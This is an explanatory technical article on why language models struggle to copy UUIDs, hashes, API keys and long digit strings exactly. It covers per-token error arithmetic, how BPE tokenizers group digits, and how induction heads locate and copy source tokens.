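# Verbatim copying of long digit strings, hashes and random identifiers by language models

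## What it takes to copy a random string exactly

Much of what a language model writes already appears in its prompt, the text it responds to. For example, a customer might ask a shop's support assistant, built on a language model, about order 3b9e06d1-7c42-4f8a-9d15-e2a7604bc83f. To find the order, the model has to copy those 36 characters into a database query. The string is a UUID (universally unique identifier), a label that software generates so that no two records share one. If the model writes a 6 for one of the 0s, the query will almost certainly return nothing, even if the other 35 characters are correct.

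Ordinary tasks can require a model to copy strings exactly. Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, describes a model that receives a list of messages, each with a UUID, and must return the UUIDs of the messages with a positive tone. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, mention that agents (models that operate other software) may have to copy parameters from a configuration file into a function call.

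In-context copying is the reproduction of a string that is present in the prompt. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a task in which the model receives a source string s₁, s₂, …, sₙ between markers, followed by a signal to copy. The model then writes one symbol at a time, each based on the prompt and the symbols it has already written. The copy succeeds only if the output is s₁, s₂, …, sₙ followed by an end marker, so the model must also stop at the right place. This requirement makes sense because a UUID with a 37th character is as useless as one with a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues' definition also allows small changes of format, such as turning a comma-separated list into a Python list, as long as the data stay the same.

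### Copying, recalling and inventing

A model can also reproduce a long string that is nowhere in its prompt, because the string was in its training data. The Stanford AI Lab calls this verbatim memorization. The usual test is to give the model the first K tokens of a passage and check whether the next L tokens it writes match the training data. In a well-known case, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports extracting *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* effectively verbatim from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Models can also memorize strings that look random. A table in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an accuracy of 1.00 for a fragment of web-page code that contains a SHA-384 hash, and labels the fragment a common attribute. A model can memorize a hash that web developers paste into many pages much as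 it memorizes a famous sentence.

Models probably haven't memorised most identifiers. The Stanford AI Lab found that models need a fair number of repetitions to memorise a sequence verbatim, and that well-trained models find sequences with shuffled tokens harder to memorise than ordinary text. A UUID that a program generated this morning cannot be in the training data at all. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) train models on fresh random strings for the same reason in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, and they note that private keys and phone numbers often look much like such strings. Tests of copying should also use fresh random strings rather than sample identifiers from documentation, which a model may well have memorised.

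Inventing a string is a different failure, which experiments by Speicher and colleagues help illustrate. They trained models repeatedly on one random string. At first most of the models learned only which characters the string used and picked among them at chance level; they learned the sequence later. A model that has learned the alphabet and format of an identifier but not its content will write a well-formed one. For a random (version-4) UUID, its chance of producing the right one is 1 in 2¹²², or about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. A format check alone therefore can't distinguish a copied identifier from an invented one.

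### Identifiers and their random bits

The number of random bits in a string measures how much information a model has to copy from the source because it can't be predicted. A character chosen uniformly at random from an alphabet of A characters carries log₂ A bits. That is about 3.32 bits for a decimal digit, 4 for a hexadecimal digit and 5.95 for a character from the 62 digits and upper- and lower-case English letters.

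*RFC 9562* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the internet standard for UUIDs, defines a UUID as 128 bits, written as 32 hexadecimal digits with four hyphens. Version 4 fills 122 of these bits at random and uses the other six to mark the version and variant. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the lengths of the common hashes. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message, so it is not random. But a model that sees only the hash cannot predict one digit from another, so for copying, a hash is equivalent to a random string.

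API keys, the passwords with which one program identifies itself to another, have no common format. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has described a typical one: a short prefix for the type of key, 30 random characters and a six-character checksum. (GitHub calls its keys tokens, which has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.)

| String | Length | Alphabet | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
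| Ten-digit phone number | 10 | decimal digits | at most 33 |
| Version-4 UUID | 32, plus 4 hyphens | hexadecimal digits | 122 |
| Version-7 UUID | 32, plus 4 hyphens | hexadecimal digits | 74 |
| SHA-1 hash | 40 | hexadecimal digits | 160 (size of the hash) |
| SHA-256 hash | 64 | hexadecimal digits | 256 (size of the hash) |
| GitHub access key | 40, of which 30 random | letters and digits | 178 |

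The phone number's 33 bits are an upper limit, since real phone numbers begin with area codes from a short list. Version-7 UUIDs also have a predictable part, because their first 48 bits give the time of creation in milliseconds. If a program creates two within the same second, their first eight digits will nearly always match. When both appear in one prompt, they are near twins, meaning identifiers that share a long fragment.

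GitHub (2026) announced that the keys it issues to installed apps would grow from 40 characters to about 520, with the exact length depending on the data inside. Not all of those characters are random, but a model copying a key still has to reproduce every one.

### Why nothing repairs a wrong digit

Ordinary language uses more characters than its information requires, and this redundancy lets readers repair errors. In "the ambulence arrived within minutes", a reader can identify and correct the wrong letter from the rest of the word alone, and the sentence confirms the correction. Redundancy also helps a model copy English. Even if the model retrieves the source badly, once it has written the beginning of "ambulance" it will supply the end from its general knowledge of the language.

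In a hash, by contrast, all sixteen digits are equally likely at every place, whatever stands to the left and right. Suppose a model writes 7 where the source has 4. The result is a possible hash, exactly as plausible as the right one, and nothing in the remaining 63 digits points to the error. Nor could general knowledge have prevented it, because a model that had to guess the digit would be right one time in sixteen. A correct digit thus has to come from the source, and this is what makes random identifiers useful for studying how models copy. (The fixed parts are exceptions. A model can get the hyphens of a version-4 UUID right, and the 4 that opens its third group, without consulting the source at all.)

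Checksums restore a little redundancy. In GitHub's format, the last six characters encode a 32-bit number computed from the rest of the key with the standard CRC32 algorithm. A program can repeat the calculation and reject a damaged key without querying GitHub's database, and only about one random corruption in four billion would go undetected. But the checksum does not give the position of the wrong character or its correct value. A model also does not normally compute the checksum while it writes, and instead copies those six characters as it copies the others. UUIDs have no checksum, and a program can check a copied hash only if it has the original file to hash again.

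### How a model writes the next piece of a string

Language models read and write tokens, which may be single characters, groups of digits or whole words. Hale ran a 36-character UUID through OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and got 24 tokens. Other tokenizers split text differently.

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

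pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. What counts is the difference between scores. Suppose only two candidates are in play, the right token and one rival. If the right token leads by 9.2, it gets a probability of about 0.9999, and if the lead shrinks to zero it gets one half. This lead over the strongest rival is the logit margin.

The decoding procedure chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred draws. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* stresses, the output depends on both the model's weights and the decoding procedure, so either may cause a copy error.

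A language model gets information about the source through attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process tokens in a series of layers, and attention is the operation in each layer that moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the position where the model is about to write, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. For every position available to it, the head computes a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

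To copy a string, some attention head has to give nearly all its weight to the position of the next token in the source. If two positions holding different tokens score equally well, each gets half the weight and the head returns a blend of the two tokens, at most one of which is correct. The scores can depend on the tokens themselves and, through a positional encoding, on their relative positions. Induction heads, the best-known copying heads, use the tokens themselves to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then promote the token that followed it.

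### The arithmetic of rare errors

Let e be the probability that the model gets a token wrong when everything before it is right, and suppose that e is the same for every token. A string of T tokens then comes out perfect with probability

(1 − e)ᵀ.

With e = 0.0001, or one error in ten thousand tokens, a model copies a 24-token UUID correctly with probability 0.9976. About one copy in 417 fails, so a developer who tried a hundred UUIDs would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no failures. At T = 10,000, the length of about 417 such UUIDs, the same model produces a perfect copy with probability 0.37. Raising that to 0.99 would require e to fall to about one in a million. Even a constant error rate makes exact copying less likely as length grows, so a decline with length does not by itself prove that later tokens are harder to copy.

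The decoding procedure also affects whether a copy is exact. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9999 at every step. Sampled decoding then copies all 10,000 tokens correctly 37 per cent of the time, whereas greedy decoding always does, because the correct token is always the most probable one. If a greedy copy does fail, running it again is unlikely to help, since the same prompt should give the same output. Under greedy decoding, e is therefore best understood as a share of tokens across many strings, not as an independent risk on each run.

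The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, and there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. Some strings are much harder to copy than others. Guo and colleagues report that leading models copy random text almost flawlessly but often fail on long blocks of repeated characters. If a model made no errors on 99 per cent of strings and had an error rate of 0.01 per token on the remaining 1 per cent, its average rate would still be 0.0001. But at 10,000 tokens it would copy 99 per cent of strings perfectly, not the 37 per cent the formula predicts. An average error rate can therefore be a very poor guide to how well a model will copy a particular string.

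Errors also tend to cluster, because the model bases each new token on what it has already written, including any mistakes. If it finds its place in the string by matching what it has just written, a wrong token may make it lose that place or continue from another one. The later errors raise the count of wrong tokens but don't affect whether the copy is perfect. If errors came in runs of ten, an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens would mean one run per 100,000 tokens, and a 10,000-token copy would have about a 90 per cent chance of being perfect.

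This is why it matters whether a study reports exact-match or per-character accuracy. Exact-match accuracy is the share of trials in which the whole output equals the source. Per-character accuracy is the share of characters that are correct, and it can make copying look much more reliable. A model that gets 99 per cent of characters right, independently of one another, copies only 53 per cent of SHA-256 hashes without a mistake. Per-character accuracy can also understate how well a model copied. If a model drops the first digit of a hash and copies the other 63 correctly, every later digit is one place too early, and a position-by-position comparison will score the output at around 6 per cent.

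Speicher and colleagues avoid this problem with a per-token measure. At each position, they give the model the correct preceding tokens and check only whether its most probable next token is right, so one error cannot affect later positions. This suits the study of single steps, but measuring how often a model generating on its own returns a usable identifier requires exact match.

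## How tokenizers cut up digits, UUIDs and hashes

The tokenizer cuts a UUID into tokens before the model processes it, so the model never receives the characters separately. The positions of the cuts determine how many steps the model needs to copy the UUID and which tokens an attention head has to find in the source.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use some form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. Singh and Strouse (2024) describe how it works in *Tokenization counts*. Before training the language model, the developer runs BPE on a large sample of text. The vocabulary starts with single bytes, and each digit or English letter is one byte. The algorithm counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, makes the most frequent pair a new token, replaces that pair throughout the sample and counts again. It stops when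 the vocabulary reaches the size the developer set.

Suppose the sample contains 2020 six times, 2019 five times and 1920 twice. The pair 20 occurs 19 times, more than any other, so it becomes the first new token. After that replacement, the most frequent pair is 1 and 9, with seven occurrences, so 19 becomes the second new token. The third is 2020, formed from two adjacent 20 tokens.

To cut up new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the same order. With these three merges, a four-digit number can take from one to four tokens: 2020 is one token, 2019 becomes 20|19, 2018 becomes 20|1|8, and 3457 stays 3|4|5|7.

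Before BPE merges anything, the tokenizer divides the text into pieces using a splitting pattern, which is a regular expression (a formula for matching text). BPE then merges only within each piece. GPT-2's pattern separates digits from letters and punctuation but keeps a run of digits of any length together, along with a space in front if there is one. Some tokenizers don't separate digits from letters at all. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, calls this approach "learned" and notes that it can produce tokens containing both letters and digits.

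### Why GPT-2 cuts numbers irregularly

GPT-2's pattern leaves whole numbers intact, so the merges alone determine where they are cut, and the merges depend on frequency in the training text. Common numbers, such as recent years, got their own tokens. Less common numbers are split into whatever frequent fragments fit. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) shows 2249 split as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1. These consecutive numbers are each cut in a different place, and no two share a token.

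The blog post *bpe blues +* counts the tokens in every number from 0 to 9999, with a space in front of each. Of the three-digit numbers, 45 per cent are one token and 55 per cent are two. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0 per cent are one token, 95.7 per cent are two and 2.4 per cent are three. Even round numbers are split inconsistently, with 2500 kept as one token, 3500 split into 35|00 and 4500 into 4|500. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3's tokenizer is also inconsistent and may have a token for one three-digit string, such as 710, but not for the next, 711.

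GPT-2 can therefore need different numbers of tokens to copy two account numbers of the same length. Changing one digit can also change the tokens on both sides of it.

### One digit or up to three

Developers removed most of this irregularity by changing the splitting pattern. Meta's Llama 1 and 2 make every digit a separate token, so they need only ten digit tokens. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 split a run of digits into groups of up to three and give every possible group its own token. That takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tokens, because 013 and 13 are different strings. A ten-digit phone number takes ten tokens under the first method and four under the second.

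A pattern that permits groups of three digits doesn't guarantee three-digit tokens, because the vocabulary must also contain them. In an example from *TokSuite*, the pattern cuts "username12345" into username|123|45, but the vocabulary has no token for 123, so the result is username|1|23|45. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, trained tokenizers with UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE, using patterns that allowed groups of three digits. The resulting vocabularies contained no token with two or more consecutive digits.

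Some current open models split numbers into single digits, and others use groups of up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen models among those with single digits, and OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama versions among those with tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. The source code of *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent reimplementation of OpenAI's tokenizer library, gives the same rules for Qwen 2.5 and 3, Llama 3 to 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and groups of up to three digits for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek evidently changed its rule, since Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes the earlier DeepSeek-V2 as using single digits. *Motif 3* (2026) is the technical report on another recent model and includes a pattern with groups of one to three digits.

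### Grouping from the left or from the right

When a number's length isn't a multiple of three, one group has to be shorter. A regular expression matches from left to right and normally matches as many digits as it can, so the short group comes last and 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. This is called left-to-right grouping. Right-to-left grouping gives 1|234|567, the same division that people make with commas. Both methods give the same groups when the length is a multiple of three, as in 123456.

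Developers who group digits from the right usually do so for arithmetic, because each group then covers the same place values in every number. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that uses this rule. The first version of the tokenizer's pattern made the regular-expression engine retry an enormous number of possible matches, so a single document with a long run of digits could take minutes to tokenize. The developers replaced it with a three-stage procedure that limits runs to 510 digits, splits off a leading group of one or two, and cuts the rest into threes. For runs of up to 510 digits, it makes the same cuts as the original pattern.

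Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer of its Claude models, so outsiders have had to infer the rule. Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, did this with a copying task. He asked Claude 3 to copy the number 1000 and limited the length of its reply. With a limit of one token the reply was empty, with two tokens it was 1, and with three it was 1000. The last token must therefore have been 000, which points to grouping from the right, since grouping from the left would have produced 100 first. (The empty reply suggests an invisible token before the number, which Buckley couldn't explain.)

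*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern reverse-engineered from Claude's tokenizer that splits digits into groups of one to three, as GPT-4o's does. The paper treats right-aligned groups as a separate variant, so its Claude pattern appears to group from the left, which would conflict with the earlier inference. Anthropic may have changed the rule after Claude 3, or one of the two inferences may be wrong.

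| Rule | Models | 4155550132 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Merges decide | GPT-2, GPT-3 | depends on the merge table |
| One digit | Llama 1 and 2, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 4 1 5 5 5 5 0 1 3 2 |
| Up to three, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, gpt-oss, Llama 3, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Motif 3 | 415 555 013 2 |
| Up to three, from the right | Arcee Trinity Large, Claude 3 (inferred) | 4 155 550 132 |

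### A phone number with and without its country code

Suppose a customer record contains the phone number 4155550132, and a message in the same prompt gives it with the country code, as 14155550132. The extra digit at the front makes little difference to a human reader. Under left-to-right grouping, however, it moves every boundary:

4155550132 → 415|555|013|2

14155550132 → 141|555|501|32

The two versions share only the token 555, which covers the fourth to sixth digits of the ten-digit number in the first version and the third to fifth in the second. The next token is 013 in the first version and 501 in the second. When both versions are in the prompt, 555 is therefore an ambiguous token, meaning one that occurs more than once in the source with different successors.

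If the prompt contains only the longer version and the task is to write the number without the country code, the model has to write 415, 555, 013 and 2 in its usual left-to-right groups. Only 555 is also a token in the source, and the token that follows it there is not 013. A person could copy the number and leave out one digit, but the model has to work out which digits its tokens contain and regroup them.

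With right-to-left grouping, the short number becomes 4|155|550|132 and the long one 14|155|550|132, so the last three tokens match. But right-to-left grouping has the same weakness when a digit is added at the end. Appending a 7 to the short number gives 41|555|501|327, which changes every token. Left-to-right grouping would give 415|555|013|27 and change only the last.

Using one token per digit avoids the problem altogether, because adding a digit at either end leaves the other tokens unchanged. But tokens then repeat much more often. In 4155550132, the digit 5 occurs four times, followed three times by another 5 and once by a 0. The digit 1 occurs twice, followed once by a 5 and once by a 3. Both tokens are therefore ambiguous. When the same number is split into 415, 555, 013 and 2, no token repeats.

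Separators can also keep token boundaries fixed. In their arithmetic experiments, Singh and Strouse wrote 8302080 as 8,302,080 to make OpenAI's models process it as 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer likewise starts a new group of digits after each hyphen in a phone number, so 415-555-0132 and 1-415-555-0132 both contain 415, 555, 013 and 2.

### Letters and digits in UUIDs and hashes

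Hexadecimal strings mix digits with the letters a to f, and most current patterns cut wherever one changes to the other. GPT-4's pattern takes digits in groups of up to three and never joins them to anything else. It takes a whole run of letters as one piece, together with the character before it if that character is a space or a punctuation mark. Other punctuation forms its own pieces. The UUID 3b9e06d1-7c42-4f8a-9d15-e2a7604bc83f therefore becomes

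3|b|9|e|06|d|1|-|7|c|42|-|4|f|8|a|-|9|d|15|-e|2|a|760|4|bc|83|f

This splits the UUID into 28 pieces. The first three hyphens stand alone because digits follow them, while the fourth joins the letter e after it. (GPT-2's pattern would keep all four separate, because it lets only a space join the letters that follow.) Qwen's pattern differs only in taking digits one at a time, so it splits the same UUID into 34 pieces.

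The tokenizer may split a piece into several tokens. Every group of one to three digits has its own token in GPT-4's vocabulary, but runs of letters still go through the merges, and the result depends on frequency. A hash that begins 5e0437218d9fab62 is cut into the pieces 5|e|043|721|8|d|9|fab|62. If the vocabulary has a token for fab, that piece is one token; otherwise it becomes two or three. A run that spells a common word, such as face, is more likely to have its own token than one such as fdbc.

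Grouping from the left moves boundaries in a hash too, but the effect is usually brief. Suppose two nearly identical hashes contain a44719c and 344719c. The tokenizer cuts the first as a|447|19|c and the second as 344|719|c, so the shared fragment 44719 has no token in common. After the c, the boundaries match again, because a letter always ends a group of digits. A string of decimal digits has no letters to restart the grouping, so inserting one digit near the beginning of a thousand-digit number shifts all the later groups, and any later token that matches its counterpart in the old version does so by chance.

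Right-to-left grouping gives less uniform results in hashes, because implementations differ in what they treat as the end of a number. The procedure for Arcee Trinity Large first isolates the whole run of digits, so 7604 in the UUID above would become 7|604. Hugging Face published a short pattern that adds right-to-left grouping to Llama 3's tokenizer, but it requires a word boundary after the digits, and regular expressions don't count the change from a digit to a letter as one. The pattern would therefore pass a test with ordinary numbers but fail to match 7604 before bc, which Llama 3's original rule would cut from the left as 760|4.

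API keys also contain capital letters. GPT-4's pattern ignores case, so it splits the fragment k7RmT2vQ into k|7|RmT|2|vQ before merging. GPT-4o's pattern also cuts where a capital follows a lower-case letter, a rule OpenAI designed for words and variable names such as "userName". It splits the same fragment into k|7|Rm|T|2|v|Q.

### How many tokens a UUID takes

The figure of 24 tokens per UUID has circulated among developers. *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* attributes it to "one published benchmark" and links to Hale's article. The article does contain a benchmark, but 24 is the token count for the one UUID that Hale ran through OpenAI's tokenizer, not an average.

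A count of 24 tokens is typical for a random version-4 UUID. GPT-4's pattern splits a run of n digits into n/3 pieces, rounded up, and keeps a run of letters as one piece. A hyphen adds a piece only if a digit follows it. Each hexadecimal character not fixed by the format is a digit with probability 10/16, which gives an average of about 22 pieces per UUID. The average token count is slightly higher because some runs of letters need more than one token. If each digit is a separate piece, the average rises to about 31 pieces.

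The token count of an individual UUID can be far from the average. If all 32 hexadecimal characters were digits, the groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12 would take 3, 2, 2, 2 and 4 tokens, for a total of 17 with the four hyphens. If digits and letters alternated throughout and every group began with a digit, all 36 characters would be separate tokens. Both cases are extremely rare, but they show why two identifiers of the same length can take different numbers of steps to copy.

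The same calculation for a SHA-256 hash, with its 64 hexadecimal characters, gives an average of about 35 pieces under GPT-4's pattern and 55 with single digits. The hash contains 256 bits either way, so a model that uses fewer tokens has to get more information right at each step. A three-digit token carries about 10 bits, roughly three times as many as a single digit. Token counts from two tokenizers therefore don't measure the relative difficulty of copying.

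### How neighbouring characters move the boundaries

The character before an identifier often changes when a model copies it, for example from a space in a customer's message to a quotation mark in a database query. In GPT-2 this can change how even a plain number is tokenized, because the tokenizer joins a space to the digits after it. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows this with the text "2 + 2 = 4". GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into five tokens, and the two 2s are different tokens because the second includes a space. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into seven, with the spaces before the second 2 and the 4 as separate tokens, so both 2s are the same token.

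A preceding space can also change how GPT-2 divides the digits. *bpe blues +* reports that 362 after a space becomes two tokens, the first containing the space and the 3 and the second containing 62. Without the space, 362 is one token. A model that copies 362 from the middle of a sentence into quotation marks may therefore have to write a token that doesn't occur in the source.

With newer patterns, the preceding character can affect how an identifier is split if the identifier begins with a letter, but not if it begins with a digit. For example, when an identifier starting with e2a7 follows a space, GPT-4's pattern puts the space and the e in one piece. After a quotation mark at the start of a line, it joins the quotation mark to the e. In JSON data, where a colon and a space usually come before the quotation mark, it joins the space to the quotation mark and leaves the e alone. Only the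 first run of letters is affected, and the rest of the identifier keeps its tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* includes a pattern that removes the effect of quotation marks and hyphens by isolating every punctuation mark.

Claude's tokenizer seems to have its own rules for neighbouring characters. When Buckley tested Claude 3, both 7 and a7 counted as two tokens, while 7a counted as three. The extra token before a number apparently disappears when a letter comes first. In the revised Claude pattern included in the October 2026 reconstruction, a space doesn't join the letters after it if it follows a digit or certain other characters.

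These rules determine how the prompt is split, but a model can write the same string with different tokens because it can choose any token in its vocabulary. Hugging Face observed this when it gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a few examples with digits grouped from right to left. The model had trained on left-to-right groups, but it wrote its answers in right-to-left ones. A model can therefore copy 4155550132 exactly by writing 4|155|550|132 when the prompt contains 415|555|013|2, even though the two sequences share no tokens.

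## How attention heads copy by matching what came before

A model usually writes a copy with the same tokens as the source, so at each step it has to find one token in the prompt. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described how a pair of attention heads does this in small two-layer transformers, and named the second head an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for models of any size, using a prompt in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

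### The two steps

Suppose the source is 8 3 5 1 3 9, with one token per digit, and the model has copied 8 3 5 1 so far. The next token should be 3.

The first step happens in an early layer. A previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, and adds information about that earlier token to the position's representation. Each position in the source then holds two pieces of information:

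| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Stored predecessor | start marker | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The second step happens in a later layer, where the induction head forms a query from the current token, 1, and compares it with the stored predecessors. Only position 5 has a stored 1, so the head attends there and raises the logit of the token at that position, 3.

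Write xⱼ for the token at position j and t for the position of the last token written. The query comes from the current token and the key from the stored predecessor, so the attention score for position j is

s(t, j) = q(xₜ) · k(xⱼ₋₁).

For prefix matching, this score has to be high when the two tokens are the same and low when they differ. Call the resulting attention weights a(t, j). If we ignore what later layers do with the result, the head then changes the logit of each token v by

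Σⱼ a(t, j) C(v, xⱼ),

where C(v, x) is the amount that attending to token x adds to the logit of v. The head copies if C(x, x) is large and the other entries are small.

The predecessor xⱼ₋₁ determines where the head attends, and the token xⱼ determines what it writes. Neither formula depends on the tokens having occurred together in training. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the head applies a general rule rather than looking up memorised token sequences. This is why a model can copy a UUID that a program generated a minute ago.

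The model needs a cue for the first digit, because it has not yet copied anything to match. One solution is to put the same marker before the source and before the copy, so that the model can match the marker and copy the digit that follows it. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) formatted the input this way for some of the small models in *Born a Transformer*. They also put an end marker after the source, which the model finds by the same matching rule once it has copied the last token.

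The two steps have to happen in order, so an ordinary transformer with one layer can't form an induction head. Olsson and colleagues used this to test the explanation. They altered the attention layer so that each position's key became a mixture of its own key and the previous position's:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number learned in training and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. Ordinary models with two or more layers go through a short phase early in training in which induction heads form and the models suddenly get much better at using earlier text. A one-layer model with the altered keys went through this phase too, whereas a normal one-layer model did not.

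Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, whose representations include each token's position. In this mechanism, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there. This still depends on matching the current token, so a token that occurs twice causes the same problem.

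### When a token has two successors

The model has now copied 8 3 5 1 3. The current token, 3, is ambiguous because two positions in the source have 3 as their stored predecessor. Position 3 holds a 5, and position 6 holds the correct next digit, 9.

The copy makes an error more likely because the head can attend to it as well as the source. The model has already written 3 5 in the copy, so a second 5 also matches. If the head matches on only one token and the three scores are equal, 5 gets two thirds of the weight and 9 gets one third. If the model then writes 5, it will probably go on to write 1 and 3 and return to the same point, where the matches are now three 5s and one 9.

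Matching on the last two tokens solves the problem, because the pair "1 3" occurs only once in the source and 9 follows it. A simple score for such a head is

s(t, j) = b·[xⱼ₋₁ = xₜ] + c·[xⱼ₋₂ = xₜ₋₁],

where each bracket is 1 if the tokens are equal and 0 if they are not. The 9 scores b + c and each of the two 5s scores b. Ignoring the positions that don't match at all, the 9 gets a share of

exp(c) / (exp(c) + 2).

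With c = 0 this is one third, as before. For the 9 to get 99 per cent of the weight, c has to be about 5.3. The second token therefore has to make a large difference to the score. If it made only a small difference, the head would still return a blend of 5 and 9.

An induction head that matches two tokens needs more information than a basic one, which matches only one. The previous-token head has already stored xₜ₋₁ at the query position t, but the key position j also needs the token two places back. Another early head could attend two places back, or a second previous-token head in a later layer could pass on what the first one stored. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads that match on more than the preceding token as a more complex form of the same circuit.

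The match may have to reach much further back than two tokens. If two similar identifiers share a fragment of k tokens and then differ, a model that has just copied the fragment has to match at least k + 1 tokens to distinguish them. How often a shorter match is ambiguous depends on the tokenizer, as the next section explains.

### Evidence that heads match on more than one token

The standard test for induction heads, which uses a repeated random sequence, is poor at showing whether a head matches on more than one token. Olsson and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, so few tokens occur twice in a short random sequence before it repeats. One token is nearly always enough to find the right place, so a head that matches on one token will score about as well as a head that matches on five.

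*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that matches on a pair of letters. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 equations such as "kc = f", in which the letters stood for elements of mathematical groups and changed meaning between sequences. There were only 16 letters, so each one occurred dozens of times in a long sequence. If "kc = f" had already appeared and the model had to complete "kc =" again, neither k nor c alone could identify the right equation.

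One head out of 32 did most of this copying. Todd and colleagues measured its effect by taking its output from a sequence with a repeated equation and inserting it into a sequence without one. On average this raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head attended to the answer in the earlier copy of the equation. Todd and colleagues compare it to the n-gram heads that other researchers have described, which match on several preceding tokens.

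When Todd and colleagues inserted a second equation with the same left side and a different answer, "kc = j", the same head attended to both answers and promoted both. This is relevant to near twins because a pair of tokens with two successors is as ambiguous for this head as a single token with two successors is for a simpler one. The head also attended to the reversed equation, "ck = f", when the exact one was missing. That is often a good guess in algebra, but in an identifier 13 and 31 are different fragments. The model had learned from data that rewarded such guesses, so this doesn't show that language models trained on ordinary text confuse such fragments.

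For those models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Veitsman and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to copy strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, written with spaces so that each character was one token. Copying was nearly perfect even when characters could repeat. If the characters of a 50-character string are drawn evenly from the 62 letters and digits, about 55 per cent of them also occur elsewhere in the string. A model that relied on one-token matching would have to guess what follows many of these, so the Llama and Qwen models must use something more. They could be matching longer sequences or keeping track of their position in the source, and accuracy alone can't show which.

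### What happens without the matching heads

Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction circuit to see whether copying depends on it. They compared forward copying with backward copying, in which the source 8 3 5 1 9 becomes 9 1 5 3 8. In principle, both can use the same previous-token head, which stores each token's predecessor. Once the model has written 5 in a forward copy, an induction head attends to the source token whose stored predecessor is 5 and copies that token, 1. In a backward copy, an anti-induction head attends to the 5 in the source and copies its stored predecessor, 3.

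Veitsman and colleagues used 100 random strings of lower-case letters with no repeated letters, and their analysis covered strings of three to ten letters. They tested pretrained models, which saw ten worked examples before each string, and versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) for one direction of copying.

Deleting whole heads could have damaged other functions, so they removed only the connections that make up the circuit. In a first run, they stopped every source position from receiving information about its predecessor and saved the resulting keys and values. In a second run, they changed only one thing, inserting a saved key wherever a token in the copy attended to the position after its counterpart in the source. To disable the anti-induction heads, they instead inserted a saved value wherever a token in the copy attended to the same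 token in the source.

| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Induction heads removed | Anti-induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward copying | accuracy falls to zero | no effect |
| Backward copying | no effect | accuracy falls to zero |

The pretrained models showed the same pattern less strongly. Veitsman and colleagues describe removing induction heads as having a catastrophic effect on forward copying and a negligible effect on backward copying. Removing anti-induction heads severely impaired backward copying but left forward copying intact.

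This is strong evidence that the circuit is necessary, since each intervention broke performance on one task but not on another of the same length that used the same letters. But the strings were short and no letter repeated, so one-token matching always works on them. A real hash repeats its sixteen possible digits many times, and the experiment doesn't show how models handle those repeats. It also doesn't show how many heads matter, because it changed all of them at once.

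The results also help explain why pretrained models copy forward more accurately than backward. According to the theory that Veitsman and colleagues use, the two directions should be equally hard for transformers. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned for backward copying, its anti-induction heads grew stronger and most of the difference in accuracy disappeared. They attribute the original difference to training on ordinary text, which rewards predicting what comes after a repeated word far more than predicting what came before it.

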